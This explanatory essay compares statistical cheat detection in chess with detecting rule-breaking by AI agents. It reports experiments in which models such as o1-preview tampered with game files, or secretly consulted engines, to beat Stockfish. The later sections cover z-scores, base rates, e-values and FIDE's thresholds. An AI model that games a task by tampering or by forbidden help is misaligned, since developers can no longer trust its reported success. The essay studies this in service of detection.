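# Cheat detection in chess and online games as a model for detecting rule violations by AI agents

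## Forbidden help in games and forbidden shortcuts in AI training

Cheat detection in games tries to establish, from a player's moves, behaviour or equipment, whether the player secretly broke the rules. Chess federations, chess websites and the companies behind online shooting games all practise it. AI developers face a related problem with agents, which are programs that carry out a task through a series of actions. Developers train agents by rewarding success, and an agent can sometimes succeed by breaking a rule while nobody is checking. One remedy is to add a detector to training, a system that scores or flags behaviour as a likely violation. Chess organisations have some twenty years of experience with statistical detectors and with people who try to evade them.

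### Engines, ratings and centipawn loss

The standard way to cheat at chess is to take advice during a game from an engine, a chess program far stronger than any human. In 1997 IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and a leading specialist in chess cheating, told the Los Angeles Times in *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play* that "ordinary code running on our smartphones can destroy any human player", including Magnus Carlsen.

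Faster chips account for part of this change and better programs for the rest. An engine looks ahead through possible moves and replies and scores the positions it reaches. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) traces large gains in strength to adding a neural network to the scoring step of older search programs without losing their speed. Stockfish, the engine that appears most often below, is one of these programs. Anyone can download it free, and the Stockfish team reports that version 19 gains up to 44 Elo points over version 18.

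An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the gap between two ratings gives the expected score between the players, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. If one player stands d points above the other, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 200 rating points therefore predicts about 76% of the available game points, and a lead of 400 about 91%. The 44-point gap between the two versions of Stockfish predicts a 56% score for the stronger one. Carlsen's rating peaked at 2882, the highest any human has reached. The Computer Chess Index (2026) puts Stockfish 18 between 3553 and 3665, depending on how much time the engine has to think. Taken at face value, that gap means Carlsen would score one or two points in a hundred games against Stockfish. The comparison is rough, because engines earn those ratings against other engines.

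Engines are also used to measure how well a person played, usually by centipawn loss. They score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of the value of a pawn. If the best move in a position leads to a score of +80 for the player and the move actually played leads to +45, the centipawn loss is 35. The average loss over a game is lower when the player's moves are closer to the engine's. A low average proves little by itself, since some positions offer only one sensible move, which even a beginner will find. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* notes that simple agreement with an engine has known pitfalls as a test, and that Regan and others built models that account for the difficulty of the position and the strength of the player.

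### Two kinds of violation

The rules of chess forbid using an engine during a game, but not when preparing for one. Top players constantly use engines to prepare, going through a rival's past games to find moves that will surprise that rival. The board looks the same whether a player memorised an engine's move last week, which is legitimate, or read it off a phone during the game, which is cheating.

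The first kind of violation, forbidden help, is hard to detect from the moves alone because every move is legal and a strong enough honest player could have made it. Direct evidence exists only away from the board. Organisers have caught players slipping off to the bathroom to consult smartphones, and Regan described to the Los Angeles Times a 2013 case in which a player felt buzzes on the thigh, in Morse code, probably from a phone in a pocket. If nobody finds a device, the accuser can only infer cheating from moves that are too good, too often, for someone of that rating. Regan calls this task a "wicked problem". The inference always has some probability of error and usually needs many moves.

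The second kind is tampering, in which the cheater changes the game itself, for example by moving a piece while the opponent is out of the room or by altering the computer file that stores the position. No sequence of legal moves leads to the result, so anyone with a complete record can replay the game and find where the rules were broken. A single instance is enough to prove tampering, without any comparison to how an honest player of the same strength would have performed. However, a cheater who can also edit the record can remove the evidence.

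### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The developer has the agent attempt a task many times, gives each attempt a numerical reward, and adjusts the agent to make the actions in well-rewarded attempts more likely. The adjustment depends only on the reward, so if a chess win earns one point, training reinforces a win by undetected tampering as much as an honest one. The effect is worse when the agent cannot beat its opponent honestly, because then only dishonest attempts earn any reward.

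Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. The essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* defines it by the gap between the goal, which is what people want from the agent, and the proxy, which is the test they actually apply. A reward hack does well on the proxy and badly on the goal, whether or not the agent intends to deceive. The essay adds that if the test is faulty on even some training tasks, training may reinforce hacking on those tasks, and the agent may then hack on new tasks too.

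A detector narrows the gap between goal and proxy because the developer can subtract a penalty from the reward of a flagged attempt or drop the attempt from training. The detection rate is the share of real violations that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags wrongly. A detector that catches 80 of 100 violations and also flags 10 of 1,000 honest attempts has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In training, the 20 missed violations would keep their reward, while the 10 honest attempts would be penalized or dropped. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging an attempt reduces false positives but misses more violations.

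### The Palisade chess experiment

In February 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, published an experiment on reward hacking in chess. According to TIME, which saw the study in advance, the researchers told seven language models to beat the chess engine Stockfish, which none of them could do by playing fairly. The models entered their moves by typing commands on a computer that also held the game's files, and they had a scratchpad for their reasoning. The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February.

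OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of trials. The other five models (OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview) tried to cheat only when the researchers gave them hints, which could be slight. Klein wrote in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, a report for Chess.com, that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from almost never cheating to cheating in more than two thirds of games once the prompt described Stockfish as "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion".

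Both kinds of violation occurred. Fortune (2025) reported that some models used Stockfish to choose their moves while others overwrote the game's own scripts. In one trial that TIME described, o1-preview was losing and wrote in its scratchpad that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then changed the stored position to one so favourable that its opponent resigned. Forbidden help was easier to detect here than in human chess, because a model must issue a command to start a second copy of Stockfish, and the researchers could read the commands. A human player's glance at a phone does not appear in the game record. Statistical detection is needed for AI agents only when they get forbidden help in a way that the log does not record.

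Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told TIME that the percentages are approximate because companies alter their models without announcing it. Early tests of o1-preview gave higher rates, but the researchers left them out of the final study after the rates fell. Heavy public demand for R1 made its servers unstable and cut its thinking time, so the study probably understates how often it could have succeeded. The researchers suspected that reinforcement learning was the cause, since o1-preview and R1 were among the first language models to receive it on a large scale. The experiment cannot settle this because it compared finished models and trained none. Also, o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models too, and they did not cheat. TIME left open whether OpenAI had patched this particular behaviour or changed something more general.

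### Was it cheating?

Critics objected to calling this cheating. They argued that editing a game file is ordinary for a programmer who wants to check that Stockfish resigns a lost position, and is cheating only when a win is supposed to demonstrate skill at chess. In their view, the models had little reason to think they were being tested on that skill, because the instructions asked for a win, the system gave them free access to the files, and the prompt encouraged them to look around. David Joerg of Chess.com made a similar argument in Klein's report, saying that someone who asks an AI to get from one point to another without banning jetpacks should not be surprised if it builds one. Alfaro, in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, complained that talk of models developing deceptive strategies on their own implied a basic form of consciousness.

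Defenders of the study answered that chess has settled rules, that the models know them, and that most of the models did not tamper with the game under the same default instructions. The last argument is weaker than it looks, because some of those models may simply have lacked the skill. Klein reported that some could not work out how to cheat.

Later experiments address the dispute more directly by varying the instructions. For *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran a chess test by Goodhart Labs in which an agent plays Stockfish and can reach another engine through a connection left open on the same machine. The original prompt said that the test measured the ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms", which no agent can do by its own play. The researchers changed this to chess ability "with other players". The share of games in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra consulted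 the other engine fell from 90% to 15%, and the share for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 30% to 0%. Each figure is based on only 20 games, but a drop from 18 games to 3 is too large to attribute to chance. The critics were right that an impossible task produces much of the behaviour.

Unclear instructions do not explain all of the cheating. For their own benchmark, Phan and colleagues built chess and Go tasks that start from favourable positions, and told the agents that they were in a tournament meant to evaluate their playing ability. They counted a game as cheating if the agent asked an engine for moves or wrote directly to the game's files, so their rates combine forbidden help with tampering. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated. GPT-6 Astra cheated in 25% of games, GPT-6 Sol in 82%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in every game. The prompt did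 not explicitly forbid engines, so the critics' objection may still apply to some of these results. Yet when the researchers added the words "Don't cheat!" to the chess task, Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in 87% of games, while GPT-6 Astra stopped entirely. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested five models in text-based games, also found that instructions to obey the rules reduced hacking but did not end it.

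Palisade Research repeated the experiment with a later OpenAI model, o3, and reports a larger effect than before, but gives no figure. A follow-up by Gerson and Aditya is more informative. They adapted the set-up in a two-week project on chess and a larger version of tic-tac-toe, and gave the agent an honest alternative to hacking. It could buy a hint that revealed the best move, at a price in points that they varied. In tic-tac-toe, a win earned 10 points and a loss took away 1, so an agent that paid 11 for a hint and won ended up no better off than if it had lost. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly bought hints when the price was low and turned to hacking as it rose. At 11 points they almost never bought one. The results are preliminary, with 20 runs at each price. The researchers themselves point out that an agent that cared only about points would hack every time and never buy a hint.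 Something that the results don't explain held these models back, and it had less effect as the price rose.

Human cheats also weigh what they could gain against the chance of being caught, and detectors in chess and online games work partly by deterring them. In the experiments above, the detector had no effect on the agent because the researchers tested finished models and didn't feed its verdicts back into training. Once a developer makes the detector part of the reward, its verdict on each attempt influences the agent's later behavior, over far more attempts than any human cheat could make. What can we learn from human cheaters about a detector that developers train an agent against?

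## What a suspicious score can prove: base rates and repeated tests

Detectors for chess, shooter games and AI agents all produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score justifies a penalty. That decision depends on the same probability theory in all three.

### Z-scores and tail probabilities

A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a result exceeds what is expected of an honest player. Regan (2013), in *Littlewood's Law*, calculates it from the number of times a player chose the engine's move:

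z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation.

If a model predicts 50 such choices from a player of a certain rating, with a standard deviation of 5, a player who makes 70 has a z-score of 4.

When honest results follow the bell curve, every z-score has a tail probability, which is the share of honest performances that score at least that high. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) gives this share as 1 in 44 for a z-score of 2, 1 in 741 for 3, 1 in 31,574 for 4 and about 1 in 3.5 million for 5. So 100,000 honest performances will yield about three with a z-score of at least 4, and the score alone can't distinguish those three from cheating.

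These figures assume that the counted events are independent. Moves in a game are not quite independent, because several may belong to one plan, so Regan lowers his z-scores by 10–15%. A 15% cut turns a raw score of 4 into 3.4, which honest players reach about ten times as often as 4.

### Base rates and Bayes' rule

A tail probability is the chance that an honest player reaches a given score. A tribunal needs to know how likely it is that a player who reached that score is honest, which also depends on the base rate, the share of all players who cheat.

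Suppose a test catches 60% of cheaters and wrongly flags 1 honest player in 1,000. If 1% of 10,000 players cheat, the test flags 60 of the 100 cheaters and about 10 of the 9,900 honest players, so about 86% of the flagged players are guilty. If only 1 in 5,000 cheats, the test has the same error rates but flags an average of 1.2 of the two cheaters and again about 10 honest players, so only about 11% of the flagged players are guilty.

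Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line:

odds of guilt after a flag = odds before it × (detection rate / false-positive rate).

Here the ratio is 0.6/0.001, or 600. Multiplying by it turns odds of 1 to 99 into about 6 to 1 in favour of guilt, and odds of 1 to 4,999 into about 8 to 1 against. The table applies the rule to stricter thresholds, with the detection rate held at 60%.

| Base rate | Share of flagged players who are guilty: 1 false flag in 1,000 | z-score of 4 or more | z-score of 5 or more |
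|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 92% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 86% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 11% | 79% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6% | 65% | 99.5% |

Regan roughly estimates the base rate of cheating at 1 in 50 to 1 in 100 for online chess and 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 for in-person chess. The Court of Arbitration for Sport requires "comfortable satisfaction" of guilt, which Regan interprets as 99% to 99.9% confidence. He concludes that a z-score of 4 may be enough to meet this standard online, but an in-person case needs 5.

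The table makes high thresholds look more reliable than they are, because fewer cheaters reach them. Regan argues that this makes no difference. He calculates odds of 600 to 1 that a player with a z-score of 4 cheated, if 2% of online players cheat. He keeps that figure even if the test catches only a tenth of cheaters, because he says brilliant honest players would then also reach 4 a tenth as often. But a z-score of 4 is supposed to mean that 1 in 31,574 honest performances reaches it, however often cheaters do. If that holds, a 10% detection rate cuts the odds to about 60 to 1, a 98% probability of cheating, which falls short of his own standard.

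The prosecutor's fallacy is reading a test's false-positive rate as the probability that a flagged player is innocent. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a flagged player's chance of being innocent was 14% in one of the pools above and 89% in the other. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, find this fallacy in a public accusation based on a winning streak. Regan warned in *Littlewood's Law* that "the computed odds are not the odds of cheating". Those odds are an estimate of how often a policy of punishing such scores would punish someone wrongly.

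Lindley's *A Statistical Paradox* (1957) showed that, with enough data, a result can be significant at the 5% level while the hypothesis it seems to refute remains 95% probable. Over 100,000 moves, a z-score of 2 reflects a tiny excess of good moves, and a player who used an engine would probably have produced a much larger one.

A clean result is also weak evidence that a player is honest. In the pool with 100 cheaters, the test misses 40 of them and clears about 9,890 honest players, so a clean result lowers the chance that a player is cheating only from 1% to 0.4%.

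The base rate changes as an agent learns during training. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of attempts at first, and penalties bring that down to 1 in 5,000. The share of flags that are correct then drops from 86% to 11%, although the detector has not changed. A developer can accept more false flags than a tribunal can, because a wrong penalty in training doesn't damage anyone's career, but at 11% most penalties would fall on honest behaviour.

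### Selection

A tail probability applies to a performance that the tester chose without looking at the result, but in practice people test whoever has just done surprisingly well. *Littlewood's Law* compares players to marbles of varying brightness. Someone who blindly draws an exceptionally bright marble from a bag of 100 has been lucky, but anyone who spills the bag onto a carpet and picks the marble that catches the eye should expect it to be bright.

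The size of the effect is easy to calculate. If each of n independent tests has a false-positive rate a, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − a)^n.

If a test wrongly flags 1 in 100 honest players, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one player in an honest field of 100. Regan imagines an open tournament of 100 players in which one scores like somebody rated 250 points higher. A test gives that player a z-score of 2.5, which an honest player would reach by chance about 1 time in 160. Regan advises doing "absolutely nothing", because the result is probably just a chance outlier in a field of that size.

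The relevant pool may be much larger than one tournament. Regan counted about 1,000 performances a week in a digest of chess events. Typically, one of those players will have a 1,000-to-1 weekend by chance, and because good moves produce good results, that is likely to be the player everyone is talking about. A test of that player alone therefore still has to account for the rest of the pool. At 1,000 performances a week, honest play produces a z-score of 4 about every seven months, 4.5 about every six years and 5 about every sixty years. Regan proposed requiring a z-score of 5 when there is no evidence besides the statistics.

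Accusers can also test the same player with different events, engines and statistics, looking for a suspicious result. An honest player who faces twenty independent tests at a 1% threshold has an 18% chance of failing at least one. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests brings the overall error rate back to about 1%, but an outsider cannot make this correction if the accuser reports only the most striking test.

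Evidence from another source can justify a lower score threshold. Few honest players carry a phone during a game, so a high score from one who does is unlikely to be a coincidence. Regan contrasts this with green sneakers, which are rare but have nothing to do with cheating. A heavy sweater in hot June weather falls between the two. If ten players a year wear one, and honest players reach the score once in 2,000 performances, the combination will implicate an innocent player about once in 200 years. If officials keep a list of ten such oddities, this will happen about once in 20 years.

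Websites can also combine a score for move quality with one for behaviour, such as mouse clicks and switches between windows. If the two are independent z-scores with equal weight, the combined score is (z₁ + z₂)/√2. Two scores of 3.5 give 4.95, which honest players would reach about once in 2.7 million cases. If the scores are not independent, the formula exaggerates the evidence.

### Checking after every game

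Testing one player repeatedly creates the same problem. Suppose a site tests each game separately and wrongly flags 1% of honest games. An honest player then has a 50% chance of being flagged at least once within 69 games and a 99% chance within 500. A stricter threshold only delays the false flag. At a z-score of 4, the chance reaches 63% after 31,574 games, and some people play that many quick games online.

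Testing the whole record after each new game is better but still raises the false-positive rate. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, describe how McPherson explained this to doctors running clinical trials. Testing accumulating data ten times, each at the 5% level, raises the overall false-positive rate to nearly 20%. If testing continues indefinitely, a false alarm typically becomes certain, as Ramdas and Wang (2024) explain in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*. This happens because new games eventually far outnumber old ones. After 1,000 games, the first ten make up 1% of the record, so the z-score is almost independent of what it was after those ten. Given enough nearly independent scores, one will cross any fixed threshold, although for a high threshold that could take far longer than a player's career.

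McPherson's remedy was a stricter threshold for each look at the data. With ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. But the tester must decide on the number of looks in advance, and a chess site does not know how many games a player will play.

### E-values and Ville's inequality

A newer method, based on e-values, lets the tester check the results after every game and stop at any time. An e-value is a nonnegative number calculated from the data, with an expected value of at most 1 if the player is honest. Ramdas and Wang explain it as a bet in which a sceptic pays one dollar and receives the e-value in dollars. If the player is honest, the sceptic can't expect to profit, so a large payout is evidence against honesty.

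Suppose an honest player's accuracy reaches a high mark in 10% of games, and the sceptic guesses that a cheater's would reach it in 40%. The betting factor for a game is the probability of the result under cheating divided by its probability under honest play. That gives 0.4/0.1 = 4 for a game that reaches the mark and 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 for one that doesn't. For an honest player the expected factor is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the bet is fair.

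The sceptic starts with one dollar and stakes everything on each new game, so the factors multiply. Here is an invented sequence:

| Game | High accuracy? | Factor | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 2/3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | yes | 4 | 2.7 |
| 3 | yes | 4 | 10.7 |
| 4 | no | 2/3 | 7.1 |
| 5 | yes | 4 | 28.4 |
| 6 | no | 2/3 | 19.0 |
| 7 | no | 2/3 | 12.6 |
| 8 | yes | 4 | 50.6 |
| 9 | yes | 4 | 202.3 |

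The site flags a player when the product reaches 1/α, which keeps the chance of ever flagging an honest player at or below α. For α = 1%, the threshold is 100, and this player crosses it after game 9.

The rule rests on Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. For an honest player, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Suppose the sceptic starts with one dollar, makes only fair bets, and stops on reaching 1/α dollars. If P is the chance of ever getting there, the sceptic's expected money is at least P/α. Fair bets cannot raise that expected value above the starting dollar, whatever the stopping rule, so P is at most α. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) notes, for example, that the chance of ever doubling your money in a sequence of fair bets is at most 50%.

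Being free to stop at any time weakens the claim the site can make. If it had decided beforehand to examine exactly nine games, it could have reported that an honest player reaches the mark five or more times only about once in 1,100 attempts. Ville's inequality gives a bound of 1 in 202. The true error rate may also be lower than the permitted rate. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) mentions a nominal 5% test that falsely rejects only 3.2% of the time, and derives lower thresholds for some cases.

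Stopping early can also reduce the data a test needs. Ramdas and Wang simulated a test of whether a coin lands heads 50% or 60% of the time, with both error rates set at 5%. A fixed-length test needs 280 tosses. A sequential test needed about 139 on average, rejecting fairness when the product reached 20 and accepting it when the product fell to 0.05.

The sceptic must choose each bet before seeing the game, and a bad guess about how cheaters play means missing some of them. In the example, a cheater who reaches the mark in 20% of games, twice the honest rate, will usually escape, because the product tends to shrink when the rate is below about 23%. A cheater can also play badly on purpose, since between three and four ordinary games cancel one suspicious game. To guard against a wrong guess, the sceptic can split the money among several bets, a method that Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues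 (2022) describe in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. This works because the average of several e-values is still an e-value.

### What e-values leave unsolved

Turk and Polson built a test of this kind for chess, which converts the p-value of each game (its tail probability under honest play) into a betting factor. A site that uses the test doesn't need to correct further for the number of games it monitors, but it does need to correct for the number of players. If it monitors 10,000 honest players at α = 1%, it may eventually flag as many as 100 of them. Turk and Polson claim that neither correction is needed, but they write elsewhere in the paper that the threshold needs care when a site monitors many players.

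Under the correction in *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020), a site with K players flags the k players with the highest e-values, where k is the largest number for which each of those e-values is at least K/(αk). With 10,000 players and α = 1%, the threshold is one million if only one player is flagged and 20,000 if 50 are. This keeps the expected share of honest players among those flagged at or below α, even if the players' results depend on one another. The site must use each player's current e-value. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) gives a constructed case in which using each player's highest past e-value instead raised the error rate to about 1.08 times α.

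The base rate still matters after either procedure. In a pool with no cheaters, every flag is false, and the correction only makes flags rare. The product of 202 in the example is also the likelihood ratio for Bayes' rule, provided that cheaters reach the mark in 40% of games. With that ratio, the probability of guilt is 67% if 1% of players cheat, but only 4% if 1 in 5,000 does.

E-values don't correct for selective data either, so the sceptic has to count every game from a starting point chosen in advance. Leaving out the first game of the example would raise the final product from 202 to 303, and starting the count at the beginning of a good run would raise it much more. Ramdas and Wang note that no method based only on the reported data can overcome this kind of cherry-picking.

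The test's most serious weakness is that its model of honest play can be wrong. A junior who has improved faster than the official rating shows might honestly reach the mark in 25% of games instead of 10%. The bet is then no longer fair, so the product tends to grow and the site will eventually flag the junior, typically after about a hundred games. Turk and Polson warn that improvement, new openings and different time controls can all make honest games look abnormal. During the pandemic, official ratings stood still while young players kept improving, and Regan describes estimating their true strength as his most important scientific role in that period.

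## Statistical models of chess moves

Calculating a z-score requires an estimate of how an honest player would have performed. In chess, the most established estimate comes from the system that Regan put into use in 2011 and that FIDE, the world chess federation, relies on. For every position a player faced, the system predicts how often an honest player with the same rating would choose each legal move.

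### Turning engine values into probabilities

Regan and Haworth published the core of the method in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011). An engine evaluates every reasonable move in a position to the same depth. The model receives only the gap in value between each move and the best one, so it has no information about the pieces or the board.

The gaps need adjusting because players make larger errors when one side is ahead. Regan, Macieja and Haworth report in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* that the average error is almost twice as large at an advantage of about half a pawn as in a level position. They suggest that people judge differences in proportion to the overall advantage. The model therefore shrinks gaps in lopsided positions, counting each small step on the engine's scale at value v as 1/(1 + |v|) of its length. If the best move keeps the game level, a move that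 loses x pawns has a scaled gap of ln(1 + x).

Two numbers describe the player's skill. Sensitivity, s, measures how well the player notices small differences between moves, and a lower value is better. Consistency, c, measures how reliably the player avoids large mistakes, and a higher value is better. If p₁ is the probability of the best move and δᵢ is the scaled gap of move i, then

pᵢ = p₁ ^ exp((δᵢ/s)^c),

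and the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1. For the best move the gap is zero and the exponent is 1. Every worse move has an exponent above 1, and raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller.

Suppose a position offers three moves. A keeps the game level, B loses a tenth of a pawn and C loses a whole pawn. From games played in 2006–2009, Regan and Haworth fitted s = 0.080 and c = 0.513 for players rated 2700. For B this gives (0.0953/0.080)^0.513 = 1.094, and exp(1.094) is about 2.99. The same steps give 20.6 for C, so p₁ has to satisfy

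p₁ + p₁^2.99 + p₁^20.6 = 1.

Trial and error gives p₁ = 0.68. The table adds a player rated 1600, for whom s = 0.168 and c = 0.431.

| Move | Engine value | Scaled gap | Exponent (2700) | Probability (2700) | Exponent (1600) | Probability (1600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0 | 1 | 68% | 1 | 61% |
| B | −0.10 | 0.095 | 2.99 | 32% | 2.19 | 34% |
| C | −1.00 | 0.693 | 20.6 | 0.04% | 6.31 | 4.5% |

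The two players find the best move almost equally often, but the weaker one gives away the pawn more than a hundred times as often. A detector that counted only matches with the engine would miss most of this difference, so Regan also tests the size of a player's errors.

Regan calls the equation a "monstrosity" in his lecture notes (University at Buffalo, *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 5*, 2025) but defends it because it fits. The usual model of choice in economics multiplies p₁ by a factor for each option instead of raising it to a power. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (Regan, 2024) reports that this simpler model grossly underestimates how often people choose the second- and third-best moves, while Regan's model underestimates it only slightly.

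The basic equation still makes two false predictions. It gives moves of equal value the same probability, but players prefer the one that the engine lists first. Regan initially corrected for this by making the second-listed move 0.58 times as likely as the first. The equation also makes the best move the most likely choice even for a beginner.

He later traced both problems to how a move looks before deep analysis. An engine searches in stages, and some moves that look good at a shallow depth turn out badly at a greater one. Weaker players are more likely to fall for them. The current version of the model also uses the values from shallower depths, and in about 15% of positions it predicts that the player will most likely choose an inferior move. Regan estimates that this change raises the share of moves predicted correctly by two or three percentage points and the z-scores of cheating players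 by about 0.5.

### Building the z-score

For each position, let r be the probability that the model gives to the engine's first choice. An honest player's expected number of matches is the sum of these probabilities. If the choices are independent, each adds r(1 − r) to the variance, like the toss of a biased coin. The z-score is therefore

z = (observed matches − Σr) / √(Σr(1 − r)).

If the probability of a match, r, is 0.4 in 100 positions and 0.7 in another 100, the expected number of matches is 110. The variance is 24 + 21 = 45, so the standard deviation is 6.7. A player with 130 matches has a z-score of 3.0.

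The formula gives almost no weight to forced moves. If the player also faces 50 positions with an obvious reply, each with r = 0.99, and plays that reply every time, the observed count rises by 50 and the expected count by 49.5. The raw match rate rises from 65% to 72%, but the z-score barely changes.

Real tournaments show why the baseline has to depend on the positions. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal tied for first at Montreal in 1979. In a talk to FIDE, *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*, Regan (2013) reports that Tal matched the engine on 61.6% of moves, the highest rate in the tournament, and Karpov on 49.9%, the lowest. The model predicted 56.8% for Tal and 51.0% for Karpov, although Karpov had the higher rating. Hans Niemann matched the engine on 71% of moves in one game, but Regan told The Spectrum, his university's student newspaper, that the model predicted 69%.

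Moves that belong to one plan are not independent, so honest results vary more than the formula predicts. To correct for this and for faults in the model, Regan and Biswas, in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, multiplied the standard deviation by 1.15 for matches with the engine's moves and by 1.4 for average error. In the example, the first correction lowers the z-score from 3.0 to 2.6, which is equivalent to treating the 200 moves as about 150 independent ones. Regan now sets the correction separately for each rating level.

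The full system calculates three z-scores. One measures agreement with the engine's first choice, another also counts moves tied with that choice, and the third compares the average scaled loss with the expected loss. Regan combines them into one overall score.

### Intrinsic Performance Rating

The model can also run in reverse. Instead of taking s and c from a player's rating, Regan fits them to the player's own moves and converts them into a rating, which he calls the Intrinsic Performance Rating. To make different performances comparable, he calculates the average error, e, that a player with those values would make on a fixed set of reference positions. In the version by Regan and colleagues,

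rating = 3571 − 15,413 × e.

Players rated 2700 had an e of 0.0572, which the formula turns into 2689. A player who made no errors would get 3571.

This rating measures the quality of moves regardless of results. Regan recalls one investigation of sandbagging, the practice of losing on purpose to lower one's rating. The suspects had played at a level above 3000 while losing almost all their games.

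But the ratings are imprecise for a single event. Over 18 games at Montreal, Karpov's was 2625 ± 155 and Tal's was 2730 ± 185. Very high ratings also occur without cheating. José Raúl Capablanca's was 2936 at New York 1927, long before chess engines. Regan warns against calculating a z-score from the difference between a player's rating for an event and their official rating, because it would be higher than the z-score from the proper test.

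### Validation on "Frankenstein" players

The z-scores are valid only if honest players' scores follow the bell curve. Regan checks this with millions of trials on "Frankenstein players", artificial competitors that he assembles from randomly chosen recorded games, mostly in sets of 4, 9 or 16. If the model is sound, about 1 in 741 of these players should reach a z-score of 3. When too many do, he increases the standard deviation until the upper end of the distribution fits.

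The trials are a good check on the arithmetic and on the correction for dependence within a game, but they are less informative about how much real players' scores vary. If a Frankenstein player's nine games come from nine different people, one underrated player among them has little effect, whereas a real underrated player is underrated in all nine games. Real scores could therefore vary more than scores in the trials, even if nobody cheated in the games used as training data.

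The trials also don't measure how many cheaters the system catches. Regan calls a model safe if it gives honest players normal scores and sensitive if it gives cheaters high scores. A model that gave everybody a random score from the bell curve would be safe, but it couldn't identify cheaters.

### Screening, supporting evidence and proof

In his 2013 talk, Regan proposed using the statistics as a hint for arbiters during a tournament, as support for other evidence of cheating, or as proof on their own. Using them as proof on their own would require a z-score above 5, or perhaps 4.75 or 4.5.

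FIDE uses a quick screening test to look for hints of cheating. In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (2025), Regan tells arbiters that the expected match rate over 100 moves runs only from 39% for a player rated 1400 to 61% for one rated 2800. The test compares players with broad averages of this kind and reports an index on which honest players average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. A score of 65 is an amber alert, and 75 is a red alert.

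The screening test does not account for how difficult the positions were, so even a red score is not enough to judge whether a player cheated. In 2023 it gave a score of 75 to a player rated in the 1400s who scored only 4 points in 9 games. Only the full test can support a judgment, and it most often shows that the player's positions had unusually clear best moves.

Arbiters can have screening results within an hour of the games, but the full test takes hours of computing per game because the engine must evaluate many alternatives in every position. In *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines*, Acher and Esnault (2016) needed about six seconds per position to find only the best line of play, so one machine would have taken about 50 years to analyze their 270 million positions.

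FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), which took effect on 18 November 2024, set the thresholds for judgment. FIDE's Fair Play Commission still appears to use them, since the archive on its website in 2026 included the 2022 anti-cheating rules but not these. The 2024 regulations approve only one statistical method, Regan's. Without other evidence, a z-score above 4.25 online or 5.00 in person creates a presumption of cheating, and the player must then prove their innocence. A score of 2.50 or more may support other evidence. A complaint based only on a player performing above their rating counts as "manifestly unfounded".

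FIDE calculates that a score of 4.25 in online chess gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 against fair play. This calculation, like Regan's, assumes that nearly all cheaters reach the threshold. If 1% of players cheat and only a tenth of them reach it, the odds are about 94 to 1, just short of the 99% confidence at the bottom of FIDE's range. For in-person chess, if 1 player in 10,000 cheats and again only a tenth of cheaters reach the threshold, a score of 5 gives odds of about 35 to 1. Few honest players reach these thresholds, but the stated confidence also depends on the share of cheaters who do, which nobody has measured.

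The rules also allow a presumption based on a single game, which is hard to reconcile with the larger samples Regan prefers. Even for screening, he is comfortable with 50 positions and likes to have 100, which usually takes about four games. Suppose a game supplies 30 positions in which an honest player has an even chance of matching the engine. Matching all 30 gives a z-score of 5.5, or 4.8 after dividing by 1.15, which is still below the in-person threshold on the matching test alone.

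In *On the Limits of Engine Analysis for Cheating Detection in Chess* (2015), David Barnes and Julio Hernandez-Castro searched historical records for games that resembled engine play but took place when engine help was impossible. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, summarising this work in *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go* (2020), report that such false positives are abundant. Barnes and Hernandez-Castro concluded that the moves of a single game are not safe evidence of cheating.

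Their finding is a strong argument against the common habit of running one impressive game through an engine and publishing the match rate. Accusers who do this can also count a match whenever the engine briefly prefers the player's move during its search. Regan prevents this by fixing the search depth and the range of moves in advance. The finding does not refute his method, which also adjusts for easy positions and normally combines several games.

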